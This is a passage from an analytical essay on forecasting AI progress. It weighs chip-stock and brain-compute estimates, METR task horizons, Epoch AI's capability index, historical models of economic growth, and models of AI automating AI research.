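| Growth of the chip stock | Brain = 10¹³ operations a second | Brain = 10¹⁵ | Brain = 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | late 2026 | early 2031 | spring 2035 |
| 2.5-fold a year | early 2027 | early 2032 | early 2037 |
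| Spending stays at $1 trillion a year | late 2026 | around 2040 | late 2050s |

When the stock triples yearly, a hundredfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by only ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. The main strength of this kind of calculation is that fast exponential growth makes the forecast less sensitive to its starting point. Population growth until 2031 delays the date by about two weeks. If chips do a third of their rated work, the date is exactly one year later.

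The random-walk formula roughly estimates the error in the chip trend. With four years of data, a five-year horizon and yearly growth that typically strays from its trend by a factor of 1.35, the stock in 2031 would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.7. If the stock triples every year, that equals eleven months of growth. But the formula assumes that the underlying trend persists, and the bottom row of the table shows what can happen if it doesn't.

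### The electricity and money it would take

The crossover in early 2031 requires about 4.15 billion H100-equivalents. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that 15 million needed over 10 gigawatts. That is close to the rated power of the chips alone, and a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much, according to Epoch AI. At that efficiency, data centres with 4.15 billion would need about 5.5 terawatts, or 1.6 times current world electricity output. Binder's assumptions about newer servers gave 3.3 terawatts. If chips did 40% more work per watt each year, the 5.5 terawatts would fall to about 1.1 by early 2031, which is still more than twice what the United States uses today.

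All these figures assume 8-bit arithmetic. A chip does about half as many 16-bit operations per second, so if matching a brain requires 16-bit arithmetic, it would take twice as many chips and twice as much power, and the forecast date would move back by about eight months. A forecast should use the same precision for a chip's speed and its power per operation.

Money is a harder constraint. At Binder's prices, a stock of this size would cost $118 trillion today. Epoch AI says that computing per dollar has improved by about 30% a year, which would make the stock much cheaper by 2031. But if the stock triples each year, two-thirds of it must be bought in the final year. That would cost about $25 trillion, more than a fifth of today's world output. In 2026, spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year.

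The table's bottom row shows the result if spending stays at that level, chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 30% a year and each chip lasts six years. On the central brain estimate, the crossover is then delayed until around 2040. Epoch AI similarly argues that the largest developers can't keep quadrupling their computing power for long unless AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Reaching computing parity in 2031 therefore depends as much on the economy as on chips.

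### Why equal computing is not equal intelligence

Carlsmith estimates how much computing would be enough to match a human brain, given the right software. By his central estimate, the chips in use in March 2026 matched 40 million brains, yet no one could have used them to replace the working population of a country with 40 million people. At the bottom of his range, 10¹³ operations a second, the chips in use would match the brains of all humanity by about the end of 2026, yet AI plainly can't yet do everything that humanity does. Either a brain needs more than 10¹³ operations a second, or software still wastes much of the computing that the chips provide, or both.

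Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers of advanced AI used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Companies used some of the rest to choose which advertisements and social media posts to show people.

Learning also differs from computing speed. A brain running at 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 6 × 10²³ operations in its first twenty years. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, more than thirty times as many. The resulting abilities were very different from a person's. GPT-4 was trained on far more text than any twenty-year-old has read, but it couldn't reliably carry out a project lasting a day.

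The comparison can also understate AI's abilities. A phone can beat the world chess champion with a small fraction of a brain-equivalent, because programmers found a method that suits the task. Better software and specialized hardware can likewise raise output without more operations per second. Epoch AI finds that capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw 8-bit computing grew 2.6-fold. AI could therefore surpass people at most work well before or well after the chip count reaches 4.15 billion.

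### Tasks that take people longer

Instead of counting chips, one can measure what AI systems accomplish. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests how well AI systems work without supervision, compares them with people by the length of the tasks they can complete. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They timed human experts on software and research tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve for the chance of success:

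*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty in human hours, and the AI may take far less time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports that each model attempted each task about eight times.

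Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's model o3 and a doubling time of roughly seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a revised set of tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days for the full series since 2019, but 89 days for models since 2024. By May 2026, METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

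A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours, 125 times as long as 16 hours, so reaching it takes about seven doublings. That is 1.7 years at 89 days per doubling, or 3.7 years at 196 days. Counting from March 2026, when METR evaluated the model, a year-long horizon would arrive in late 2027 on the faster trend and around the end of 2029 on the slower one. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions one doubling every four months as a possible pace for 2024, and at that rate the horizon would reach a working year in mid-2028.

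The starting point for extending the trend is poorly measured, however. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The set has too few long tasks to show where a very capable model starts to fail, so a result above 16 hours shows only that the model's horizon is at least that long, and forecasters cannot determine the recent trend from such results. Adding longer tasks is expensive. To test a 2,000-hour horizon in the same way, METR would have to pay experts to spend about a year on each task, and AI systems would have changed greatly before the experts finished.

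A 50% success rate is also a low standard for work that someone depends on. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), suggested that METR's results roughly fit a constant chance of failure per minute of human task time. The chance of success then halves each time the task grows by the length of the 50% horizon. Under this model, a system with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 5 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Seven more doublings would raise the 99% horizon to about 29 hours, so the "year-long" AI could be trusted with a few days' work at that standard. METR's own curve declines more gradually than Ord's, so it gives even shorter horizons at high reliability.

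The choice of tasks matters even more for predictions about robots. METR's main set consists of software and research tasks, most of which a computer can score automatically. When METR applied a rougher version of the method to other fields in July 2025, horizons differed by more than a hundredfold between benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Horizons were about two minutes on tests of operating a computer through its screen. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software was doubling about 0.6 times a year, several times more slowly than the horizon for AI systems at programming. If physical skills follow the self-driving trend, seven doublings would take nearly twelve years.

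### A capability score with no human mark

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids dependence on a single set of tasks by combining results from many benchmarks. Its statistical model gives each AI system an ability and each benchmark a difficulty. A system's expected score follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the difference between them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the system's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker systems from stronger ones. Because some systems are tested on several benchmarks, Epoch AI can compare two systems that were never tested on the same one, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other.

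Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, reports that Epoch AI found the best score on its index rising by about 8.2 points a year before early 2024 and about 15.5 points a year afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, had reached 166 by September 2026, according to Epoch AI, so the faster pace had continued for another year. The overall score can hide differences between fields. Astra led the mathematics version of the index with 170, but its 164 on software engineering was behind the 167 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

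At 15 points a year, the best score would reach about 230 by the end of 2030. No one knows what a system with that score could do. The index measures AI systems against one another, and no score on it corresponds to an average person, let alone to all people working together. It can be used to see whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, but not to estimate when either of Musk's predictions would come true.

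The index also depends on a supply of benchmarks that today's best systems still fail. A benchmark is saturated once leading systems score close to the maximum, and the remaining differences between them come mostly from chance and faulty questions. The best score on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, rose from about 44% in 2020, by OpenAI's GPT-3, to 86% in 2023, by GPT-4. MMLU soon stopped being useful for comparing the leading systems.

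Benchmark saturation can make AI progress look slower or faster than it is. Scores level off near 100% when a test has no harder questions left, which can look like stalled progress. Researchers build replacement benchmarks from problems that current systems fail, so scores start low and have room to rise steeply. Both curves provide little evidence of how well AI handles work that has no answer key.

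### Whether the trends will slow

Ord has also argued that one source of recent progress is running out. Since 2024, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to success. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated from charts published by OpenAI that matching the improvement from letting a model think 100 times longer would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Developers could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the cost of training, but once it is a large part, another tenfold increase makes training several times more expensive. In 2026 he said he expected progress to slow appreciably from 2027.

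Capability scores up to September 2026 show no such slowdown, but they can't refute a prediction about 2027. A more direct objection is that developers can improve their systems in other ways, such as by finding more efficient training methods, and AI systems that do AI research may find these faster. Ord's estimate also comes from one company's charts and describes the methods of 2024 and 2025.

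The leading AI companies' computing power can grow faster than the world's only until they use nearly all of its AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples. Starting from a 20% share, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. Soon afterward, they could grow only as fast as the world's total. Their recent growth therefore comes partly from a one-off gain in share, and extending it into the 2030s would eventually put their share above 100%.

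Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins memory and processors into one unit) as the manufacturing bottlenecks in 2025, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than supply. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Unlike a slowdown caused by lack of interest, a slowdown caused by a shortage gives manufacturers a reason to expand, because prices are high.

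The evidence on electricity is mixed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines had doubled every nine months since 2019, and that the largest used as much power as a medium-sized city. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so difficulty getting power had not stopped the biggest builders by 2026. A company can supply one huge site by choosing a favourable location and installing its own generators, but it can't supply a terawatt that way.

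Even if spending on chips stops growing, Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to stop abruptly in 2029. A constant budget would still add chips to the stock for years, and researchers could keep improving software with the chips they had. A slowdown would delay the chip forecast more than the task-horizon forecast. If the annual growth rate (in logarithms) halved for both, METR's 89-day doubling time would become 178 days, and a year-long task horizon would move from late 2027 to the second half of 2029. The date at which chips match all human brains would move from early 2031 to late 2035.

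## The long history of economic growth

Measurements of AI cover a few years or decades, too short a time to include a change as large as the one Musk predicts. Some forecasters therefore study how the world economy grew when people took up farming and, much later, industry. They treat those transitions as a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the one being forecast to base a first estimate on. This method requires estimates of how fast the economy grew before and after each transition, but no theory of how AI works.

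### Foraging, farming and industry

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson divided two million years of world output into growth modes, long periods when output doubles at a steady rate. For comparison, he added an earlier mode, the growth of the largest animal brains.

| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed-up over the previous mode |
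|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | | 145 to 250 times |

The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. Hanson explained that industry was replacing the older mode gradually, so growth was still speeding up towards that rate. But the predicted speed-up has not appeared. World output grew by about 3% a year in the mid-2020s, which doubles it in about 23 years. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson instead used the observed doubling time of about 15 years and still expected the next mode to double output in a week to a month, though dividing 15 years by his speed-up factors of 60 and 250 gives three weeks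 to three months.

The sample is also tiny, since only two of the speed-ups are between one kind of economy and another. If the next speed-up comes from the same distribution, a standard 95% prediction interval based on those two runs from no speed-up to about 39,000-fold. Adding the step from animal brains to foraging narrows the interval to between roughly 50-fold and 650-fold, but brain size isn't economic output. Neither interval accounts for the possibility that no further transition happens. In his December 2000 revision, Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

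The dates are even less reliable. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings of output as foraging or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave dates between 2067 and 2120. When Hanson refitted his model using only data up to 1900, he got almost the same industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, but the date when industry became dominant moved from 2020 to about 2060.

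### More people, more ideas, more output

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, instead tried to explain why growth sped up by combining two old ideas. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that when people can produce more food, their numbers grow until they are poor again. The second is that a larger population improves technology faster, because it has more potential inventors and an invention costs the same to make however many people use it.

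In Kremer's simplest model, every person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the population. Since technology determines how many people the land can feed, the population's growth rate is also proportional to its size. His data roughly fit this. In 10,000 BC, there were about 4 million people, and the population was growing by 0.0045% a year. In 1960, there were 3 billion, about 750 times as many, and the population was growing by 2% a year, about 450 times as fast. Kremer also found that among societies with no contact with one another, those that started with larger populations went on to have faster technological progress.

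Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the same feedback to world output. Without the random shocks and depreciation in his full model, the equation is:

d*Y*/d*t* = *sY*^(1 + *B*)

In this model, output *Y* grows at the rate *sY*^*B*, where *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same amount of time. If *B* is positive, the growth rate rises with output. Kremer's simplest model uses population instead of output and has a *B* of 1. Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55 for output since 10,000 BC, with a standard error of 0.05.

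With a *B* of 0.55, each doubling of world output takes 68% as long as the one before. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so the next three doublings would take 13, 9 and 6 years. Because the intervals shrink by a constant factor, an infinite number of them adds up to only about 41 years, so output would become infinite around 2060.

Roodman's own median date is 2047, and *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), his plain-language account, gives a 95% range of 16 years either way. His date is earlier than 2060 because his curve follows the whole series instead of starting from the latest doubling. That curve implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, but growth had averaged 3.7% since 2000.

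Output can't become infinite, so Roodman takes his model's prediction that it will as a sign that the equation leaves something out, such as limits on energy. In a version of the model where growth uses up natural resources, output soars and then collapses to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could either surge or collapse.

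The range of 16 years covers only the uncertainty in estimating the median date from the data. It leaves out random events that could bring the explosion well before or after the median, and the possibility that the equation is wrong. Other versions of Roodman's data moved the median to 2041 or 2060. When he stopped his series in 2000, the median was 2031, and 19 more years of data moved it to 2047. With a rival series for ancient output, also stopped in 2000, it was 2022. Hanson had fitted a curve of the same general kind and got 2004. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made the earliest such forecast in 1960, when they extended a curve of world population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026, a year in which the actual population was about 8.3 billion.

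### How little is known about ancient output

Much of the evidence for continuous acceleration comes from guesses. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Later data sets don't independently confirm these figures. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that the economic historian Angus Maddison relied heavily on the same book for his estimates before 1500. Roodman used both Kremer's and Maddison's figures.

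Errors in these figures can change whether growth appears to accelerate. By Kremer's estimates, population grew by an average of 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500. His estimate for AD 1 is 170 million. If the true number was 255 million, the averages were 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth slowed between the two periods.

Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a single transition explains the evidence at least as well as a ten-thousand-year trend. A commenter on his essay replied that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better, and that a few growth modes fit history well partly because each one gives the modeller more numbers to adjust. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the historical record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

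The disagreement affects forecasts of future growth. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains that someone who believes in growth modes may expect slower growth than Roodman's curve implies while the present mode lasts, then perhaps a much faster mode. On that view, steady growth today is only weak evidence against a later jump.

### Why acceleration stopped, and what could restart it

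Both models depend on people having more children when output rises, but in the twentieth century people in richer countries had fewer. The world average fell from about 5 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s, and population growth has more than halved since its peak of 2.1% in 1968. Extra output still funded research and machines, but it no longer led to more people who could come up with ideas. Kremer allowed for this in a fuller version of his model, where population growth falls once incomes are high enough.

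The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation in which the yearly improvement in technology *A* is proportional to *pA*^*φ*, where *p* is population and *φ* measures how existing technology affects further research. If *φ* is below 1, technology's growth rate settles at *n*/(1 − *φ*), where *n* is the growth rate of population. Progress is then steady while population grows steadily, and fades away if population stops growing.

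AI could change this because a company can build more machine workers whenever it has the money. Doubling the number of factories and machine workers would double output, even with no new ideas. Those workers would also do more research, so output would more than double, and the larger economy could build more of them. This is the old feedback between output and population, with manufactured workers in place of children, who take twenty years to grow up and train. Hanson added in IEEE Spectrum that the cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows, which would make such workers ever cheaper.

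Growth could still accelerate if labour could be manufactured, even if, as a common objection holds, ideas are getting harder to find. Roodman calculated from American research data that *φ* is about −3, in a version of the equation where the input to research is money instead of people. At that value, each doubling of technology cuts the improvement from a given budget by a factor of eight. But in his illustrative model, where labour and capital both grow with output, growth still accelerates unless *φ* is below −9, though the exact threshold depends on his other assumptions.

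*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) used this theory to assess the chance of explosive growth by 2100, defined as world output growing by more than 30% a year. At 30% a year, output doubles in about two years and eight months. Davidson argued that falling birth rates can explain why growth, after accelerating for ten thousand years, became steady in the richest countries. He considered explosive growth plausible if AI could replace people across the economy.

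Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined the same question in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). Their arguments for explosive growth were the feedback from manufactured labour, the speed at which AI workers could multiply, and the one-off jump in output if automation came quickly. They weighed these against nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They thought most of the objections were unlikely to be decisive, but still found high confidence in explosive growth unwarranted. The theory therefore forecasts what would happen if AI can replace most human labour, but provides no evidence about when it will do so.

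### The tasks that machines can't do

The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did in Schubert's day. As other work becomes more productive, such services take up a growing share of spending. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, applies this idea to AI. In its model, tasks are complements, meaning that a lot more of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Machines can then take over more tasks every year without growth accelerating, because spending shifts to the tasks that people still do. Farming, for example, shrank to a few per cent of rich countries' output as tractors and fertiliser made food far cheaper.

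How much unautomated work limits growth depends on its share of all work. In an extreme case, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, machines do the automated ones at no cost, and everyone whose job disappears can move to the remaining tasks. Output can then at most double if machines take over half of all work, grow tenfold if they take over 90%, and grow a hundredfold if they take over 99%. Tenfold growth at 30% a year takes about nine years, so explosive growth could last that long even if a tenth of work could never be automated, though it could not continue indefinitely.

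That calculation assumes fast automation and easy retraining. Training more surgeons or building inspectors takes years, so if they are the bottleneck, growth may never reach 30%. Aghion and his co-authors also found that growth can explode in their models if machines do everything, including research. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the last few per cent of tasks can be automated, or whether people could do without them.

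### What economists forecast

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, forecasts that AI will have a small effect on productivity. His paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving. It uses estimates that AI could help with about 20% of tasks and that using it would be profitable in 23% of those within ten years, so AI would affect about 4.6% of the economy. With average savings of 14.4%, total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) would rise by about 0.66% over the decade.

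The method is sound for small changes, but the result depends heavily on its inputs. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which is weak evidence about AI that writes software. Acemoglu also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research. Even if AI affected every task, savings of 14.4% would raise productivity by only 14.4%, because his formula doesn't allow for a workforce that multiplies. His forecast covers the next ten years and assumes AI much like that of 2023, so even if it is right, it may not be evidence against a later explosion.

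*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, reviews economists' models of how AI could affect growth. When AI lets machines replace labour in producing goods, growth usually speeds up and workers' share of income falls. When AI also produces ideas, growth speeds up further, in some models without limit. These results are compatible with Acemoglu's estimate, because they describe what follows if AI becomes good enough to do these things, and his estimate assumes that it won't within ten years.

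More recent work is also divided. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a frequent co-author of Acemoglu's, assumed that computers can do all valuable work. In his model, they eventually take over all the work essential to growth, and output then rises in proportion to computing power. Growth therefore depends on how fast companies can add computers, and need not accelerate without limit.

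Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, challenge even the assumption that growth is exponential. They find that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages across countries and periods. If productivity starts at 100 and gains one point a year, the first doubling takes 100 years and the second takes 200. Philippon's earlier *Additive Growth* (2023) found that the yearly gain itself increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Those steps fit occasional transitions better than Roodman's smooth acceleration. But all these data come from economies where nobody could manufacture workers, so they are better evidence about growth without general AI than about growth with it.

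### Growth rates and robot numbers

The growth rate of the world economy has changed greatly in the past, so growth of 30% a year can't be ruled out merely because nobody has seen it. But two or three transitions are too few to establish how large the next change will be, and forecasts of when it will come have been inaccurate. How fast an automated economy could physically reproduce itself is a separate question, which depends on engineering and on what industries buy from one another.

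Even an accurate forecast of growth would be little help in predicting the number of robots. At Binder's price of $30,000 each, 8.3 billion humanoids, one for each person, would cost about $250 trillion. If world output keeps growing by 3% a year from today's level of about $118 trillion, that is under 5% of total output over the next thirty years. If each robot lasted ten years, replacing them would then take about 9% of output a year. So robots could outnumber people without growth speeding up, if people wanted them and the machines worked. Growth could also speed up with few humanoids, if most of the new workers were software and larger machines did most of the physical work.

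## Models of AI improving AI

Economic growth could accelerate if companies could manufacture workers, and AI developers may be the first employers able to do so. Modern versions of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion are mathematical models that can produce either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

### When each improvement speeds up the next

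*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. Progress would then have to come from software, which here includes training methods, data and the tools built around a model.

In the simplest example, a single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to make the software twice as efficient. After two months, the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and the following doublings come faster still.

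The quantity that separates these cases is *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If *S* is the level of software and *R* is all the research effort ever spent on it, then:

*S* ∝ *R*^*r*

For software to double, *R* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). The workforce is twice as large during each doubling as during the one before, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the series looks like this:

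| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 days | 40 | 54 | 73 | 98 | 296 days |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 150 days |
| 1.2 | 30 days | 27 | 24 | 21 | 19 | 121 days |
| 3 | 30 days | 19 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 73 days |

In the bottom two rows, the intervals shrink so fast that software would become infinitely good after about nine months and less than three months, respectively. This can't happen, because a fixed set of chips can do only so much, and *r* must fall to zero as software approaches that limit. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability.

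The top row also represents fast progress. Eth and Davidson compare a roughly 30-fold gain in under a year with the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems from software and hardware together. An *r* below 1 therefore rules out an explosion but still allows a year or so of rapid progress once AI systems can do all AI research. The table also assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency doubled about every six months in the years before they wrote, and they expect a much larger automated workforce to shorten that to about a month. If the first doubling took six months instead, every figure in the table would be six times as long.

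### What past research shows about *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over their work by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Eth and Davidson rely mostly on an Epoch AI study that measured how much less computing it took each year to train an image-recognition system to a given standard, and counted the authors who published in the field. The study's central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The same method gave 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a way of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for the amount of data reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

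Eth and Davidson then raised the estimate to account for progress that the image-recognition data leave out. Counting improvements that developers make after the main training might double *r*, and counting new abilities that don't show up as efficiency might double it again. Their best guess was 1 to 4.

The adjustments are judgements, and without them the main estimate ranges from below 1 to above 1. Counting authors is also a crude way to measure research, because it ignores how good the researchers are and how hard they work. And the study measured training efficiency, while the feedback loop depends on how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run. Eth and Davidson reply that OpenAI found that the efficiency of training and of running models improved at nearly the same rate in image recognition.

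Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a lower central value for *r* of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They ran many simulations, varying *r*, the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software. In about 60% of the simulations, more than three years of progress at the recent rate took place in under a year, and in about 20% more than ten years did. On a logarithmic scale, 58% of their range for *r* lies above 1, so the 60% figure mostly reflects their uncertainty about *r*. The distance to the limits is even harder to estimate. In a comment on the paper, one author accepted that the uncertainty about those limits is far greater than the simulations allowed for, which would make very large explosions more likely.

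### Whether experiments would run short of chips

All these estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly. AI researchers test ideas by training models, so some of the progress credited to them may be due to having more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training runs of released models, and the rest for experiments and other work. If a million automated researchers had to share the chips that a few thousand people use today, most of them might be waiting for results.

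If research effort is the product of the square roots of the workforce and of the computing available for experiments, doubling the workforce on fixed chips raises research effort by only 41%. Software progress then accelerates only if *r* is above 2. At Davidson and Houlden's central value of 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency would take 26% longer than the last. In the extreme case where researchers and chips can't replace each other at all, extra researchers contribute nothing once the chips are fully in use.

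Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given kind, which in this example lowers the threshold for *r* back to 1. But they acknowledge that experiments may have to grow as AI improves, because researchers may learn little about the most advanced models from testing a small, outdated one. If researchers had to double the size of their experiments whenever efficiency doubled, they could run no more of them than before.

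Researchers can sometimes avoid large experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Automated researchers could also find bugs before a test starts, stop the test as soon as the result is clear, and spend more time on work that needs few chips, such as building better tools for existing models. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and others that training methods had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements are therefore hard to detect in small experiments, or are of little use until developers have more chips.

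In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from leading AI companies to estimate how easily researchers can replace chips. They looked at how the mix of staff and chips changed with their relative prices. Researchers could easily replace chips in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another that allowed for the growing size of the most advanced experiments. The 2026 paper, which Whitfill co-wrote, calls these findings inconclusive. It recommends that companies randomly vary the labour and computing they give research teams, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

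Training time is a further obstacle, since a company can't complete a new generation every week if training takes three months. Eth and Davidson think developers could use efficiency gains to shorten training runs. But they couldn't also use the same gains to train a larger model, so each generation would improve by less.

### How timeline models produce dates

These calculations start when AI takes over research. To estimate when that might happen, forecasters have built larger models that combine chip costs, investment and AI's abilities.

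The best-known early example is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder now called Coefficient Giving. She asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, or AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. Starting from Carlsmith's work on the brain, she guessed that such a system would need about 10¹⁶ operations a second to run. She then used several biological comparisons, or anchors, to estimate how much computing its training would take. The lowest anchor was the computing a human brain does while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations, and the highest was all the computing done by nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Cotra weighted the anchors and projected falling chip prices, better algorithms and rising budgets to estimate when someone could pay for the training.

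Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. The choice of anchor matters most, because the anchors' estimates of the training compute required differ by 17 powers of ten. The lowest anchor was too low for the methods of 2023, since GPT-4 used more compute than that without being transformative. Cotra also didn't model AI speeding up its own development, which would make the date earlier.

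Davidson added that feedback in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). His main inputs were the computing needed to train an AI that can do all cognitive work and the smaller amount needed to train one that can do 20% of it, weighted by economic value. In each simulated year, companies buy chips and improve software, AI takes over more tasks, and the additional labour speeds up research on both chips and software. His median estimate for the time from 20% to 100% automation was about three years. That estimate depends most on the gap between the two training requirements, and his central guess for the gap was a factor of about ten thousand. If the gap is much smaller, AI goes from 20% to 100% automation within months.

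Epoch AI's GATE (2025) includes the rest of the economy. Investment pays for chips and research, which determine how many tasks AI can do. Automation raises output, and an imaginary planner who can foresee the results divides it between consumption and further investment. The model projects investment, automation and economic growth. With its standard settings, the planner invests many times more in AI than companies were spending in 2025. The model's results depend heavily on the computing required for full automation and on the planner's foresight, which real investors lack. Epoch AI presents GATE as a tool for exploring assumptions, so it is better for comparing scenarios than for predicting dates.

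A December 2025 model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, uses more recent evidence. It extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizon until AI becomes an "automated coder", able to replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. Research then speeds up at a rate that depends on programming labour, computing for experiments, and research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run. The model continues until AI far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive work. The predicted date of the automated coder depends most on the time horizon it would need, and later progress depends largely on how fast research taste improves.

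In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* of April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead assumed that the time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. After three months of new evidence, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They used the same model but still differed by two years. With a doubling time of four months, the date also moves by a year if an automated coder needs a time horizon eight times longer or shorter than assumed.

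### What AI companies measured in 2026

Before 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess how much AI contributed to AI research. At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, experts disagreed about whether the use of AI in research was a step towards full automation or an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The leading companies have since published some measurements.

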